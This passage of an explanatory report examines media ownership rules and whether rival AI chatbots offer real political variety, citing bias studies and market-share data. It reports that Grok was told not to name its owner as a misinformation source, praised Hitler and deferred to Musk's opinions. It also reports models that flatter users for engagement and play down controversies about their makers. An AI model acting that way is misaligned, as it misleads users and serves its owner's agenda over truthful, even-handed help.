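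The best evidence that owners affect coverage comes from Sinclair, a large television company known for conservative commentary. *Local News and National Politics* (Martin and McCrain, 2019) used transcripts from 743 local stations in the second half of 2017, when Sinclair bought a group of stations. It compared the acquired stations with others in the same markets, so a change in local opinion could not easily explain the results. After the purchase, the acquired stations increased their coverage of national politics by about a quarter, largely at the expense of local politics, and their slant moved significantly to the right.

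Audiences at the Sinclair stations shrank slightly, so the company was probably not just giving viewers what they wanted. It may have accepted the loss of viewers because producing one national segment for every station is cheaper than covering dozens of city councils. Cost is a weaker explanation for the stations' move to the right. In 2018, anchors at dozens of Sinclair stations read nearly the same script warning viewers about false news. Most newspaper chains in Gentzkow and Shapiro's sample probably never attempted that degree of central control.

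These findings are compatible if most owners follow their customers and a few care more about politics. Ownership limits would then usually add little variety, but they would restrict how many places one determined owner could reach. This is a better defence of the limits than the claim that every owner adds a viewpoint. A national limit may also be useful even though a family in Reno cannot watch a station in Flint, because the same owner could otherwise tilt the news in both places.

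### The FCC's attempt to calculate diversity

In 2003 the FCC tried to replace its general belief about owners with a number. It wanted to loosen the flat ban on owning a newspaper and a station in the same area, and needed a way to decide where such combinations would do the most harm. Its "diversity index" adapted a formula that competition authorities use to measure concentration. The FCC estimated each owner's share of the local market for news and opinion, squared the shares and added them up:

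D = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first owner's percentage share, and n is the number of owners. A higher total means that fewer owners control more of the market. The FCC used a survey about where people got local news to assign broadcast television 33.8% of the market, radio 24.9%, daily newspapers 20.2%, weekly newspapers 8.6% and the internet 12.5%. It then divided each medium's share equally among its outlets.

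In a town with four television stations and two daily newspapers, all separately owned, each station has a share of 8.45% and each daily 10.1%. If one of the stations buys one of the dailies, the index rises by about 171 points (2 × 8.45 × 10.1), whether the station has the most popular news programme in town or almost no viewers.

In *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, found this equal division irrational. In New York City, the division gave a community college's television station more weight than the company that owned *The New York Times*. The court also thought the FCC had given too much weight to the internet, since many local news sites belonged to the same newspapers and broadcasters. It also found that the FCC had not followed its own results consistently, because the new limits allowed some combinations that raised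 the index more than others they prohibited.

The FCC could have fixed some of this by using audience figures, but then an outlet would have counted for more as it became more popular, and a successful newspaper might have lost the right to merge while a failing one kept it. The index also did not account for content, so it would have rated two conservative owners as more diverse than one owner with a conservative newspaper and a liberal station. Leaving out content kept officials away from political material, but it meant that the index measured only the spread of ownership, and a similar spread of opinion was assumed. The FCC did not use the index in its next review.

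The litigation lasted another 17 years. In 2017 the FCC repealed the newspaper-broadcast ban and loosened several other rules. The Third Circuit restored the old rules in 2019 because it thought the agency had not properly considered the effect on women and minority owners. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021). Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the FCC had asked for evidence about women and minority owners, received little, and made a reasonable prediction from what it had. He added that the law did not require the agency to do its own studies.

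The Court did not find that the ban had failed, or that ending it would leave the public with as many viewpoints. It had let the FCC impose the ban in 1978 despite inconclusive evidence, and in 2021 it let the agency repeal the ban despite thin evidence. Together, these decisions gave the FCC a lot of freedom to impose or repeal ownership limits. But in July 2025, according to the FCC's *2022 Quadrennial Regulatory Review* (2025), the Eighth Circuit struck down a rule against one owner holding two of a market's four most popular television stations. The court also held that the agency may use its regular ownership reviews to loosen rules but not to tighten them. The Third Circuit had earlier held the opposite, so the question may return to the Supreme Court. If the Eighth Circuit is right, the FCC will find it hard to restore a limit it has loosened in one of these reviews unless Congress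 acts.

### Europe's test for media mergers

Europe has moved more openly towards judging media mergers case by case. Article 22 of the European Media Freedom Act, an EU regulation adopted in 2024, requires each member state to assess mergers that could significantly affect media pluralism or editorial independence. This assessment is separate from the usual competition review, so a government could find that a merger would not raise prices but would still give one owner too much influence over opinion.

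Officials have to consider how the merger would affect public opinion and the variety of media on offer, including online, and what other businesses the owners have. They must also consider the safeguards for editors and whether the companies could survive without the merger, since blocking a sale does not preserve a viewpoint if the newspaper then closes. If a merger could affect the EU's internal market, the national authority must consult the European Board for Media Services, a body of national media regulators, and take its opinion seriously.

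The test has applied since 8 August 2025. Member states had to write it into their own law first, and some were late, so it is too early to say whether it will change which mergers go ahead. It does not cover a company that becomes dominant by attracting users instead of buying rivals. It would cover a merger between two AI developers only if at least one provided a media service or an online platform that gave access to media content.

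Hungary shows why the EU wanted common rules, since a structural rule offers little protection if the government can exempt its own supporters. In 2018 the owners of more than 400 mostly pro-government outlets gave them to a single foundation. The government declared the merger to be of national strategic importance, which exempted it from review by the competition authority.

A German case shows how difficult the assessment can be even for independent officials. In 2006 Germany's commission on media concentration stopped Axel Springer, which publishes the tabloid *Bild*, from buying the broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1. The law presumed that a company with 30% of the television audience had a dominant influence on opinion. ProSiebenSat.1 had only about 22%, but the commission converted Springer's newspapers and other media into an equivalent television audience and arrived at a combined share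 of about 42%. This method had the same problem as the FCC's index, because there is no natural way to decide how many newspaper readers equal one television viewer. In 2014, long after Springer had given up on the purchase, Germany's highest administrative court held that the commission had acted unlawfully.

### How much officials still have to judge

A fixed ownership limit avoids most of the problems of a balance mandate. To enforce a rule that nobody may own more than eight radio stations in a city, an official has to define the city and count the stations, but doesn't have to decide what issue a documentary about pensions raised or whether a report on helmets was fair. The owner also knows in advance what the rule allows and cannot lose a station for broadcasting the wrong opinion.

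But politicians can choose a structural rule for its effect on content. *Broadcast Localism and the Lessons of the Fairness Doctrine* (Samples, 2009) describes critics of conservative talk radio who wanted the government to diversify station ownership because conservatives dominated the format. Hoping that more owners will bring more views is legitimate, and the Supreme Court accepted that aim in 1978. The risk of an improper motive is greater when the rule affects only one owner.

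In 1987, Rupert Murdoch owned both a newspaper and a television station in Boston and in New York, under temporary waivers of the ban on owning both in the same city. His *Boston Herald* regularly attacked Senator Edward Kennedy. With Kennedy's support, Congress quietly added a clause to a spending bill that prevented the FCC from extending any existing waiver, and Murdoch was the only person who had one. The D.C. Circuit struck the clause down in 1988. The ban did not regulate opinions, but the power to grant exceptions had made Murdoch dependent on the government's goodwill.

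The FCC is making case-by-case exceptions to its ownership limits the normal practice. Under the final rule in the Federal Register (2026), it will review large television mergers individually and ask whether each would serve localism, competition and viewpoint diversity. It argues that a fixed limit blocks some mergers that would benefit the public, which is surely true. Wilkinson Barker Knauer's *This Week at the FCC* (2026) reports that the agency recently let Sinclair own a third station in Reno, partly because the station earned so little that an outside buyer was unlikely to run it alone. It also let Draper Media own nine radio stations in a Maryland market where the limit is seven. In both cases, the agency cited promised or expected increases in local programming among its reasons.

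An agency that can approve or refuse each merger has more power over companies than one that only checks how many stations they own. Manfredi's *FCC Killed the Broadcast TV Ownership Cap* (2026) quotes an expert who warned that the repeal would let Carr "shake down" broadcasters. Matt Wood of the public interest group Free Press told Denver7 that Carr wanted to help companies that Trump sees as "ideological allies". Carr says he wants to strengthen local stations. Whatever his motives, a broadcaster that hopes to buy another one now has good reason to avoid conflict with him.

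The sale of Paramount, which owns CBS, shows how an ownership review can lead to rules on content. Before the FCC approved the sale to Skydance in July 2025, Skydance promised that the new company's programmes would include viewpoints from across the political spectrum and agreed to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias at CBS. The FCC could not have revived the Fairness Doctrine for one network without a legal fight, but Skydance needed its approval and accepted a similar duty that was, at least formally, voluntary.

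Courts can use antitrust law to block a media merger that the FCC has approved. In March 2026 the FCC approved the purchase of Tegna, a large owner of local television stations, by its rival Nexstar, and let Nexstar own three stations in several markets. A federal judge then stopped the merger until an antitrust lawsuit is resolved, according to PBS's *Federal judge blocks Nexstar-Tegna merger until antitrust lawsuit is resolved*. He thought the merger would probably let Nexstar charge television distributors more. He also noted that Nexstar tends to combine newsrooms when it owns several stations in a market, so viewers "will lose options" for local news. A court can use the company's record to assess whether a merger would reduce the number of news sources, without judging their political leanings.

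## Whether competing AI models offer different political viewpoints

Steiner's model was about kinds of radio programme. Two later economic theories are about political slant itself, and they predict different effects from competition because they are based on different assumptions about what customers want.

### Two theories of slant under competition

In the first theory, from *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005), newspaper readers like to see their beliefs confirmed but dislike heavy distortion. A newspaper slants its coverage by leaving things out, so it doesn't have to print anything false. If unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, one newspaper can warn of a recession and quote a gloomy economist, while another predicts a recovery and quotes a cheerful one.

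The news that a paper reports is a mixture of belief and evidence:

n = wB + (1 − w)d

Here d is what the data show, B is the belief the newspaper slants towards, and w is larger when readers care more about agreement and less about distortion. Suppose readers' beliefs about the economy are spread evenly from −1 (very gloomy) to 1 (very cheerful), d is 0, and w is one half. A monopoly newspaper that wants every reader sets B to 0 and reports 0. Two competing newspapers set B to −1.5 and 1.5, which are more extreme than any reader's belief, and report −0.75 and 0.75.

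The newspapers slant that far to limit price competition. A paper that moves towards the centre wins some of its rival's readers, but it also becomes more like its rival, so both have to compete harder on price. In this example, the two effects balance when the papers are three units apart, though the most extreme readers on either side are only two units apart. If all readers hold the same belief, both papers slant towards it exactly as much as a monopoly would, and competition only lowers their prices.

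Someone who reads both newspapers can get a much fuller picture, since each prints the facts that the other leaves out. But this works only if the papers lean in opposite directions. If both lean the same way, the more slanted paper adds nothing to what the less slanted one reports.

For chatbots, the theory predicts that left-leaning and right-leaning models will be more partisan than most of their users, and that only people who consult both will get an accurate picture. But most people can use a chatbot for free, and a company that charges nothing doesn't need to be distinctive to avoid a price war. The theory therefore implies that it should move towards the political centre, where it can reach more people. Paid subscriptions would restore some of the incentive to be distinctive.

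Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, assume that customers want the truth but cannot tell which outlets are reliable. Customers tend to trust an outlet that confirms what they already think, so an outlet may slant its reports to seem reliable, even if this leaves everyone worse off. The bias shrinks when customers get independent evidence of what happened, and competition between separately owned outlets can also reduce it.

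This has some historical support. Chicago Booth's *Truth in Media* describes a scandal in which Republican newspapers eventually reported as many of the key facts as other papers did, because they feared that readers would learn the truth from a competitor and stop believing them.

This second theory predicts that chatbots will be accurate on questions that later evidence will settle, such as whether a tax cut raised revenue. It applies less to questions of value, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, because later events can't prove either side's values right. Even on factual questions, the pressure to be accurate may be weak, because usually only the user sees a chatbot's answer, while a newspaper's rivals can read its front page. Users also rarely check the answers they get. The New Republic reports that the FTC's July proposal used Anthropic research to claim that people accept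 AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time.

### Who supplies the answers

ChatGPT is still the largest chatbot, but the size of its lead depends on what is counted. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives it 56.6% of web visits to the seven largest chatbots in October, followed by Google's Gemini with 24.7%, Claude with 11.7%, DeepSeek with 3.5% and Grok with 1.9%. Squaring those shares and adding them up, as in the FCC's diversity index, gives almost 4,000. A market split equally between two companies would score 5,000, and one split equally among three about 3,300.

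Counts of web visits leave out phone apps. The research firm Graphite counted both and estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of sessions across six chatbots in September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Yet early in the year, Fortune (2026) cited figures that put ChatGPT at only 45.3% of the app market, with Gemini at 25.2% and Grok at 15.2%. The firms evidently measure different things, so a regulator could call this market either competitive or dominated by one company. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) shows a clearer trend, with ChatGPT's share of web traffic falling from about 76% to 53% in a year.

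A few companies market their models as alternatives to liberal ones. Elon Musk promotes Grok as an "anti-woke" truth-seeker. Gab, a right-wing social media site, offers a model called Arya that it says has Christian values and conservative principles. Donald Trump's platform, Truth Social, has a chatbot called Truth Search, which runs on technology from the AI search company Perplexity.

The traffic figures also miss much of the use of open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that others can run and alter them. Examples include DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen from China, Mistral from France and Meta's Llama from the United States. A party or a newspaper could adapt one of these instead of paying to train a model from scratch. That makes it technically possible to build models with a wide range of political outlooks, but it doesn't mean that people will build or use them.

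### How far the leading models differ

Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran the largest study of how users perceive political slant in AI models. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a slant, but Republicans saw a stronger one.

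People perceived the most slant in OpenAI's models, four times as much as in Google's, and the second most in xAI's. On average, they could not distinguish Google's or DeepSeek's models from neutral. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that when the researchers repeated the exercise in late summer 2025, Grok came out as the most left-leaning model and Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable lean.

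In June 2026 the Washington Post tested newer models with questions from the same study. It asked for answers of no more than 30 words, and a reporter noted whether each contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Schaul (2026) describes the method in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* The table combines the percentages from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* with the October traffic figures.

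| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments | Chatbot's share of web visits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (ChatGPT) | 80% | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 3.5% |
| Arya | 50% | Not among the seven largest |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 24.7% |

Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers, while GPT-5.5 rarely did. But nearly all the difference between models is between left-leaning and balanced ones, and none leaned right overall. This is not the division that Mullainathan and Shleifer's theory predicts, and it makes consulting several chatbots less useful. A person who asks both ChatGPT and DeepSeek will mostly get the same side twice. Adding Gemini would help, but only through internal pluralism, because Gemini's own answers are balanced. Market pluralism relies instead on rivals with opposite slants.

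Different viewpoints also matter less if few people use the models that offer them. If the five mainstream models had equal use, 48% of their answers to such questions would be purely left-leaning. Weighted by web visits, the share is about 56%. If ChatGPT has 81% of use, the share is at least 65%. These calculations assume that people get the same answers from the chatbots as the Post got from the models, which is uncertain because the Post bypassed the consumer apps.

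The Post's scoring has other weaknesses. OpenAI could not reproduce the results, and Anthropic said that Claude normally has more room to add context. The 30-word limit probably pushed some models into giving one side, though Gemini fitted both sides into it. A post titled *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* makes a different objection, that a model could mention both sides every time, which the Post would count as balanced, and still choose the left-wing policy whenever someone made it choose.

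Models may also differ on checkable questions. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) tested models on 1,056 ideologically contested questions about economic cause and effect. GPT-5.2 was right 74.4% of the time when the correct answer was the one supporters of government intervention would expect, and 64.2% when it was the one supporters of free markets would expect. Claude Haiku 4.5, from a rival company, had a similar gap in the same direction, with 68.6% and 55.8%.

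GPT-5.2's mistakes leaned towards intervention far less than those of OpenAI's older GPT-4o. Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory would predict this kind of improvement, though it might have come from better models even without competition.

Competition seems more useful for checking what a company's model says about the company itself. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some AI systems play down controversies involving their own creators. A user who suspects this can ask a model from another company, which has no such reason to protect a rival. Because the models' slants differ in these cases, cross-checking should work much as Mullainathan and Shleifer describe.

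All of these comparisons also go out of date quickly. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes a project that asks models the same questions every week. The project found signs that GPT-5 refused more requests about abortion while Texas was debating a bill on abortion pills in September 2025, then returned to normal a week later. Someone comparing models that week could have mistaken a temporary change for a lasting difference between companies.

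### What the conservative models deliver

In 2025, Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested whether chatbots marketed as conservative alternatives give conservative answers. It gave seven chatbots the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center, asking each question three times in fresh conversations and using the most common answer. ChatGPT and Llama leaned left, as did Claude when it answered. Gemini refused to answer any of the questions.

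Arya landed in the most right-wing category of the Pew quiz and rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20. It also gave inconsistent answers to 42.5% of the questions and sometimes scrambled the words of its reply. Truth Search cited conservative outlets almost exclusively, often using articles that had little to do with the question. Its answers still placed it on the left in both tests, so changing the chatbot's sources evidently did not change its political leaning.

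The Post's result for Arya is hard to reconcile with this. When Arya had to write a short answer instead of choosing from a list, it made left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab may have changed the model between the tests, or the training that gave Arya conservative quiz answers may not carry over to its writing. If the second explanation is right, a buyer who wants a conservative chatbot may get one that gives conservative answers only on questionnaires.

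Grok is even harder to place. In Brookings' tests, it had moved to the right on the Political Compass since an earlier study, but the Pew quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". In the Post's test, it gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still leaned left more often than right. In a May 2026 study, the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Grok's biased answers mostly tilted right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tilted left, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

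These results can all be right, because the tests cover different versions and subjects. On transgender rights, for example, Grok gave the Post only right-leaning arguments, which matches Musk's public position. Grok is liberal on many questions and firmly conservative on a few, which its average doesn't show. Forum AI also found factual errors in nearly 52% of Grok's answers about elections, compared with about 36% across the four chatbots, so users who turned to Grok for a second opinion would often get incorrect information.

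xAI has had more success in producing a right-leaning encyclopedia. It launched Grokipedia, which Grok writes, in October 2025 as a neutral alternative to Wikipedia. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, compared 1,394 pairs of articles about people who had served in governments around the world. They took each politician's ideology from expert ratings of the politician's party. Four AI models (Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral) then rated every article from −2, strongly biased against its subject, to 2, strongly biased in favour.

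The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's articles favored politicians from economically right-wing parties and were harsher on those from parties that support gay rights, while Wikipedia's slightly favored the latter group. The effects were modest, with a typical step to the economic right (one standard deviation) raising Grokipedia's rating by 0.22 points on the five-point scale. But politicians' ideologies explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and only 6% in Wikipedia's.

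Even Grok rated Grokipedia as slightly more biased than Wikipedia. The models varied widely in how strict they were, with Claude rating 25% of all the articles neutral and DeepSeek 87%, and the researchers did not check the ratings against human ones. But all four models found Grokipedia less neutral, so the ranking is more believable than the exact percentages. Cross-checking is worthwhile when sources slant in opposite directions, and Grokipedia and Wikipedia come closer to that than the leading chatbots do.

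### Whether people choose a chatbot for its politics

In a March 2026 poll cited by Metaxa and Engler, 46% of Americans said they used AI for news at least occasionally, and 39% said they had used it to understand politics, even if only rarely. Pollsters have paid much less attention to whether people choose a chatbot for its politics, use several, or stay with the first one they tried.

The available evidence suggests that most people don't want a partisan chatbot. In the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers that seemed unslanted highest in quality, above answers that favoured their own party. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people trusted the answers more and were more willing to use the model. These results fit the small loss of approval that Stray's team found for balanced answers. They also undermine Mullainathan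 and Shleifer's main assumption, at least for people who read a single answer in a survey.

People may behave differently over months of use. Brookings, citing earlier research, says that users tend to prefer models that share their beliefs. People may also praise balance in a survey but drift towards models that agree with them at home, as many do with news. Market shares cannot show whether people choose a model for its politics. Grok has a small share of web visits and had a much larger share of apps, but people may use it because it is built into Musk's social network X, or because they like the pictures it makes.

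Consulting several chatbots would take away much of the time voters save by using one. The New Republic, citing a New York Times report, describes Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat whose ballot listed 61 candidates for governor. He uploaded it to Claude and asked which candidates fitted his values. Claude helped him narrow the field to two Democrats, and he finished the whole ballot in half an hour. A man in Baltimore said that Claude had cut his research from about 20 hours to one. Either man could have repeated the exercise with Gemini and Grok, but people who use a chatbot to save time are unlikely to compare several, as Mullainathan and Shleifer's careful reader would.

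Many people do not choose a chatbot. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so somebody who looks up a candidate gets an answer from whichever model the search company uses. Market pluralism depends on people choosing between models, and these people may not know they have a choice.

### Echo chambers, personalisation and flattery

If more people did choose models by their politics, market pluralism would face the opposite problem, because each side might use only its own model. Brookings opposes building conservative alternatives for this reason, arguing that they would further divide the public. Hall sees an advantage in choice because no one company would dictate values to everyone, but he also asks whether chatbots that tell people only what they already believe are good for them.

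Mullainathan and Shleifer's work suggests that new competitors could add to the outlooks on offer while narrowing the range of arguments each user hears. A new conservative chatbot would mostly attract people who were already conservative. The company they left would then have fewer conservative customers to offend and could move further left.

So far, the effect of AI on political division looks mixed. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) studied political discussion on Reddit around the release of ChatGPT. As Metaxa and Engler summarise it, people moved further apart in their positions but became less hostile to each other. These changes happened without a market of partisan chatbots, so they provide little evidence of what such a market would do.

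One possible reply is that a single model can serve many outlooks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that the company would make ChatGPT's default version as neutral as it could, and that users should be able to personalise it because they disagree about what neutral means. A socialist could ask for socialist analysis and a libertarian for libertarian analysis, and neither would need a separate product. But one company could withdraw or alter any of these versions, as could Steiner's single owner of several channels.

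A user who asks for the conservative case on immigration knows the answer will argue for that side. But a model that remembers its users could infer their politics and start agreeing with them without being asked. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in 2024, and most of its large competitors have since added similar features, which store facts about users and draw on their earlier conversations.

Under the newspaper formula, a chatbot that adapts to a very cheerful user, whose belief is 1, would report 0.5 when the data are at 0. That is closer to the truth than the 0.75 from a partisan newspaper on the same side. But if ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all adapt to this user, all three will report 0.5, and the user can no longer avoid the slant by consulting a rival. Personalisation could therefore remove the main benefit of having several companies, even if their models would give different answers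 to a user they knew nothing about.

Commercial pressure could push models from adapting to users into flattering them. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) examines models tuned to win over customers, voters and social media users, and warns that such competition can damage a model's behaviour. It notes that model providers have strict safeguards around elections but nothing comparable against tuning a model to attract engagement on social media. A chatbot that learns to keep people talking could also learn to agree with their politics.

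How often this happens is unclear, partly because the usual tests would miss it. The Post tested models without personalisation, and Brookings switched off the memory feature where it could. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it measures the answers a new user would get. A regulator enforcing a balance mandate would have the same difficulty, because a model could pass every test on a blank account and still flatter its most frequent users.

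### Whether the market corrects a slant

Supporters of market pluralism can also argue that a wide range of competitors isn't necessary if customers punish obvious bias. Their best example is Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 generated pictures of racially diverse American Founding Fathers, as Roose recalls in *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here*, and of racially diverse Nazis. Conservatives were furious, and within days Google paused the tool's generation of images of people. The same month, Gemini gave no definite answer when asked whether Hitler or Musk's tweets had harmed society more, and Hall writes that Google quickly fixed that too.

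This fits Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory well, because nearly everyone could see that the pictures were wrong and could share them with people who had never used Gemini. It is less clear that competition was responsible, since Google also faced ridicule and angry politicians and would have had reason to act even if no users had left. The error was also unusually easy to spot and mock, unlike a chatbot's regular omission of the best argument for school vouchers.

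Slant in ordinary answers has lasted longer. A May 2025 study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall showed that a simple instruction could make models seem more neutral and more appealing to users. If customers reward balance, companies had an easy way to attract them. Yet a year later, only Gemini reliably gave both sides in the Post's test, and Hall told the newspaper he had expected the others to have caught up. The reason may be partly technical. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Roose that controlling the many subtle answers a model gives is still hard.

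Grok is the clearest case of a company changing its model's politics, and the pressure came from its owner, Elon Musk. In July 2025 an X user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, a new version named low birth rates. Brookings cites a New York Times analysis which found that Grok's answers to more than half of a set of political questions moved right between the May and July versions.

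Other changes had little to do with balance. According to a PolitiFact list that The New Republic summarises, xAI had at one point instructed Grok not to name Musk as a leading spreader of misinformation. In May 2025, Grok brought up claims of white genocide in answers to questions about baseball. In July, after xAI rewrote Grok's instructions to make it less politically correct, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Days later, reporters found the new Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions before answering questions on subjects such as immigration.

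xAI did not obviously lose customers over any of this. Grok's share of the app market rose from 1.6% in January 2025 to 15.2% a year later, according to figures cited by Fortune, and all of these episodes happened during that period. Grok might have grown faster without them, but the risk of losing users evidently did not stop Musk from intervening. Both economic theories assume that companies slant their output to please customers or protect a reputation, but an owner who cares about politics may accept some commercial loss, as Sinclair apparently did with its television stations.

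ChatGPT's falling share is no better as evidence of correction, because balanced models are not the only ones growing. ChatGPT lost users' attention to Gemini, the most balanced model in the Post's test, but Similarweb identifies Claude as the fastest-growing large chatbot, and 43% of Claude's answers in that test were purely left-leaning. People also choose a chatbot for its price, coding ability or prominence on their phone, and any of these could matter more to them than its answers to political questions.

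## Why models from different companies share values

Models from rival AI companies often give much the same answers. Researchers use the term "monoculture" for cases where many separate models make the same judgements or the same errors. If competing models share an outlook, market pluralism cannot offer voters much variety, however many companies there are.

### How similar the models are

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models from 27 families a policy questionnaire that Swiss candidates fill in before elections, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All the models fell in one small area of the political map. The leading models from 19 families had an agreement score of 92.3%, compared with 88.6% for politicians from the same party. There was no detectable difference between Chinese and Western models, or between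 open-weight and closed ones.

*PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models with role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged about −8, but its scores varied nearly four times as much as those of most other models.

The models differed much more when Barmettler asked eight of them to vote on 48 Swiss referendums after reading short official summaries. In German, Llama voted yes on 65% of the proposals and Grok on 6%. Some of this variety had little to do with political outlook. Grok rejected progressive and conservative proposals at almost the same rate. Mistral's model voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused to answer many of the Romansh questions. Votes that change with the language add variety without giving users a viewpoint to choose.

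Models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. On a second set, with 349 models and more answer choices, the figures were 42% and 13%.

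On the first set, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more, because more accurate models tended to share more of their remaining mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that similarity rises with ability. The most capable models, which most people would want to use, may therefore be the least useful for checking one another.

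The evidence on open-ended requests is more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 requests with no single right answer. The study converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning and measured how close those numbers were. Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while randomly paired answers scored 0.1 to 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases.

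Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs are too easy a comparison, since two answers about iPhone cases will resemble each other more than an answer about iPhones resembles one about religion. They found that answers to the same request still had a similarity score of about 0.7 when their ideas were clearly different, so much of the similarity came from answering the same question. That doesn't explain all of it, though, since the original study's pairs passed a stricter threshold of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

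Schaeffer's team also asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since antiquity, so the models may just be repeating a human habit. The researchers tried to check this by collecting human answers, but suspected that most of the submissions came from AI. In an experiment on creative tasks by Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, the models' answers were much more alike than people's. The models' answers do seem unusually similar, though probably less so than the first figures suggested.

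### Text from the same web

Developers draw much of their training text from the web, often through the same large archives. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to collections derived from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a likely reason different companies' models give similar answers.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the training data of OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, three model families whose developers publish their data and whose training collections do not overlap. They sampled about 175,000 to 474,000 documents from each of four collections used for the first stage of training, and had AI models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 95% were neutral. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.7 to 2.6 times,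 depending on the collection. In two collections used for post-training, the ratios were about 4.5 and 6.3 to 1. The classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

The researchers then scored each collection on eight issues, including migration and welfare:

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

Here S is the number of documents that support a policy and O is the number that oppose it. A collection with 300 documents for more welfare spending and 100 against scores 0.5. The researchers measured the models' own stances with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, collecting 2,160 answers to each across many different wordings.

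Across the eight issues, the stances in the training text and those of the models trained on it had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. The four first-stage collections had an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, even though the researchers had picked models with separate data. Companies can evidently train on different files that contain much the same politics.

But that result also weakens the evidence that models get their political stances from their training text. If every collection has nearly the same political profile, a model's stances will match a collection it never saw almost as well as the one it learned from. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their correlation does not prove causation. A stronger test would be to train copies of one model on text with different political mixes and compare their answers.

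Barmettler suspects that the shared values come more from post-training than from the original training text, partly because Chinese and Western models gave similar answers to his German questions. That argument assumes that the developers started with politically different text, which Ceron's results make doubtful. OLMo 3 also leaned the same way on the eight issues before and after post-training. But its post-training text was more lopsided than any of its earlier training text, so both stages could have contributed.

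### Shared raters and copied answers

A few firms supply many of the people who rate models' answers during post-training. Surge AI's *Stellar Data*, a page advertising the firm's services, lists projects with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Scale AI worked for Google, Meta and OpenAI. After Meta decided to invest $14.3 billion in Scale, OpenAI began to phase out its work with the firm and Google planned to leave too, according to Fortune's *openai is phasing out scale ai work following startups meta deal* (2025).

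Another supplier, Mercor, counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its main customers. Developers of AI models provided about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to 茄子's (2026) *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI labs also spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Mercor wants more Chinese developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

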